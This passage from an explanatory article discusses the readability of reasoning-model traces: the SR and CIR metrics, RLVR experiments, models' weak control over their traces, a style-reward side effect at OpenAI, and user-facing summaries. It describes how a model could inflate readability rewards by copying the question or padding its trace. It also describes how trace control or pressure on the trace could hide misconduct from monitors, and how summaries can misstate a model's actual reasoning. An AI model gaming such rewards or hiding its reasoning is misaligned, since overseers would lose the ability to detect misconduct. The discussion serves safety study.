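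Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace makes sense by itself. A program deletes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o mini predicts it from the remaining text, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the predictions match and 0 if they differ. A score of 0 suggests a vague trace more strongly than a score of 1 suggests a clear one, because a trace can skip steps and still score 1.

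Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

Many of the traces seem to have been unnecessary. On tasks with low final CIR and SR, the model did about as well when trained to answer immediately as it did with reasoning, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was 18 points ahead. This fits Biddulph's account of vestigial reasoning, in which training creates no pressure to improve a trace that doesn't affect the reward. Vestigial reasoning is less worrying for problems that the model can't solve without reasoning.

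The first remedy resembles DeepSeek's readable examples. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write traces as though teaching a student. They fine-tuned the model on those traces, without the answers, before RLVR. With no examples, SR ended below 0.1. Two to eight examples raised it to about 0.5, and 512 raised it to about 0.75. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The traces also showed the model how to do the tasks, so the accuracy gain may not have come from clearer writing.

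The second remedy needs no examples. It adds SR or CIR to the reward for a right answer:

$$r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

With a weight of 1, either reward generally improved both measures, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its trace. The researchers therefore also scored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

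A model could raise its CIR by adding filler before the decisive step, because CIR is highest when the answer becomes likely only at the very end. Yu and colleagues found that traces that grew longer tended to improve on both measures. These rewards may therefore work against a length penalty.

### Asking for a readable trace

Reasoning models usually don't follow instructions about how to write their traces, so telling a model to write clearly may not work, though it would be much easier than changing its training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 reasoning models on standard questions combined with instructions about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding a certain word or adding a word to every sentence. Current frontier models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4%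 of the time.

Models follow instructions about their final answers much more often than instructions about their traces. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a range of 37.8% to 69.3% for final answers, while the highest score for traces was 36.1%, from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models usually interpreted the instructions correctly. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

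RLVR made models less likely to follow these instructions. One 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, was less than a tenth as likely to follow them by the end of its training. Models also followed them less often when they reasoned for longer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) similarly found that models followed instructions in general less accurately as their traces grew.

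OpenAI doesn't know why reasoning traces so rarely follow instructions. One plausible reason is that the reward for a right answer doesn't depend on whether they do. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 supports this explanation, because it learned to follow instructions about response length once its reward depended on doing so. Models may therefore need to be trained to follow instructions about their traces, but OpenAI's study did not test this.

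Avoiding a particular word is also an arbitrary demand, and a request for plain English might work better. The results may be out of date for the strongest models, since OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra controls its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI considers it good news that models have poor control over their reasoning traces, because a model that can't shape its trace is less able to hide misconduct from a monitor. Training models to follow style instructions in their traces might weaken that protection.

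### Side effects of rewarding style

A reward for style can spread unwanted habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful.

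The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI compared responses to the same problem and found that the reward for this personality unintentionally tended to favor those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where creature words increased by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI had also used its models' responses as examples for later fine-tuning, and many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained the words. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore instructed the model to mention such creatures only when "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in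 Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

OpenAI's figures cover the responses that users see, not reasoning traces. But a readability judge could also favor certain phrases, such as "Let me break this down", without developers noticing. These preferences could spread in the same way, because developers also reuse traces for training. About 600,000 of R1's fine-tuning examples were traces from an earlier version of R1 that had already been through reinforcement learning.

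Rewards based on a model's judgment can also reduce accuracy. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

Training pressure on the trace can also make it look acceptable even when it doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure directly to its frontier models.

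### Leaving the trace alone

A developer can instead let the model reason in whatever style works and give users a readable summary. R1 partly does this by writing a short solution for the user after its trace, whereas R1-Zero gave only the final answer. To create examples of such solutions, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 write up the key steps of each trace and told it not to add reasoning that wasn't in the trace.

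DeepSeek's helpfulness reward also scores only this summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Its harmlessness reward scores both the summary and the trace. In the training stage that introduced these rewards, R1's score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges open-ended responses. The judge saw only the summaries, so a developer can greatly improve what users read without scoring the style of the trace.

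For the question about multiples of 7, a summary might read: "There are 13 two-digit multiples of 7. Seven are even, so 6 are not divisible by 2." A user can check the answer from this without reading the recounts and the garbled line. The model still has to generate the full trace, so a summary saves the reader time but doesn't reduce computation.

A good summary could score well on SR, but its CIR would be close to zero, because the model has normally settled on the answer before it starts to write the summary. The summary can therefore give a sound argument that the model didn't use to reach its answer. That may be enough for someone who only wants a correct solution, but a developer trying to find out what training has taught the model, or a monitor looking for misconduct, needs the trace itself.

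Summaries are also least reliable when the trace is hardest to read. When Jose asked a Claude model about a garbled passage, it replied that it was confused, but a model trained to produce clear summaries might write a plausible explanation instead. A user who sees only the summary could not tell.
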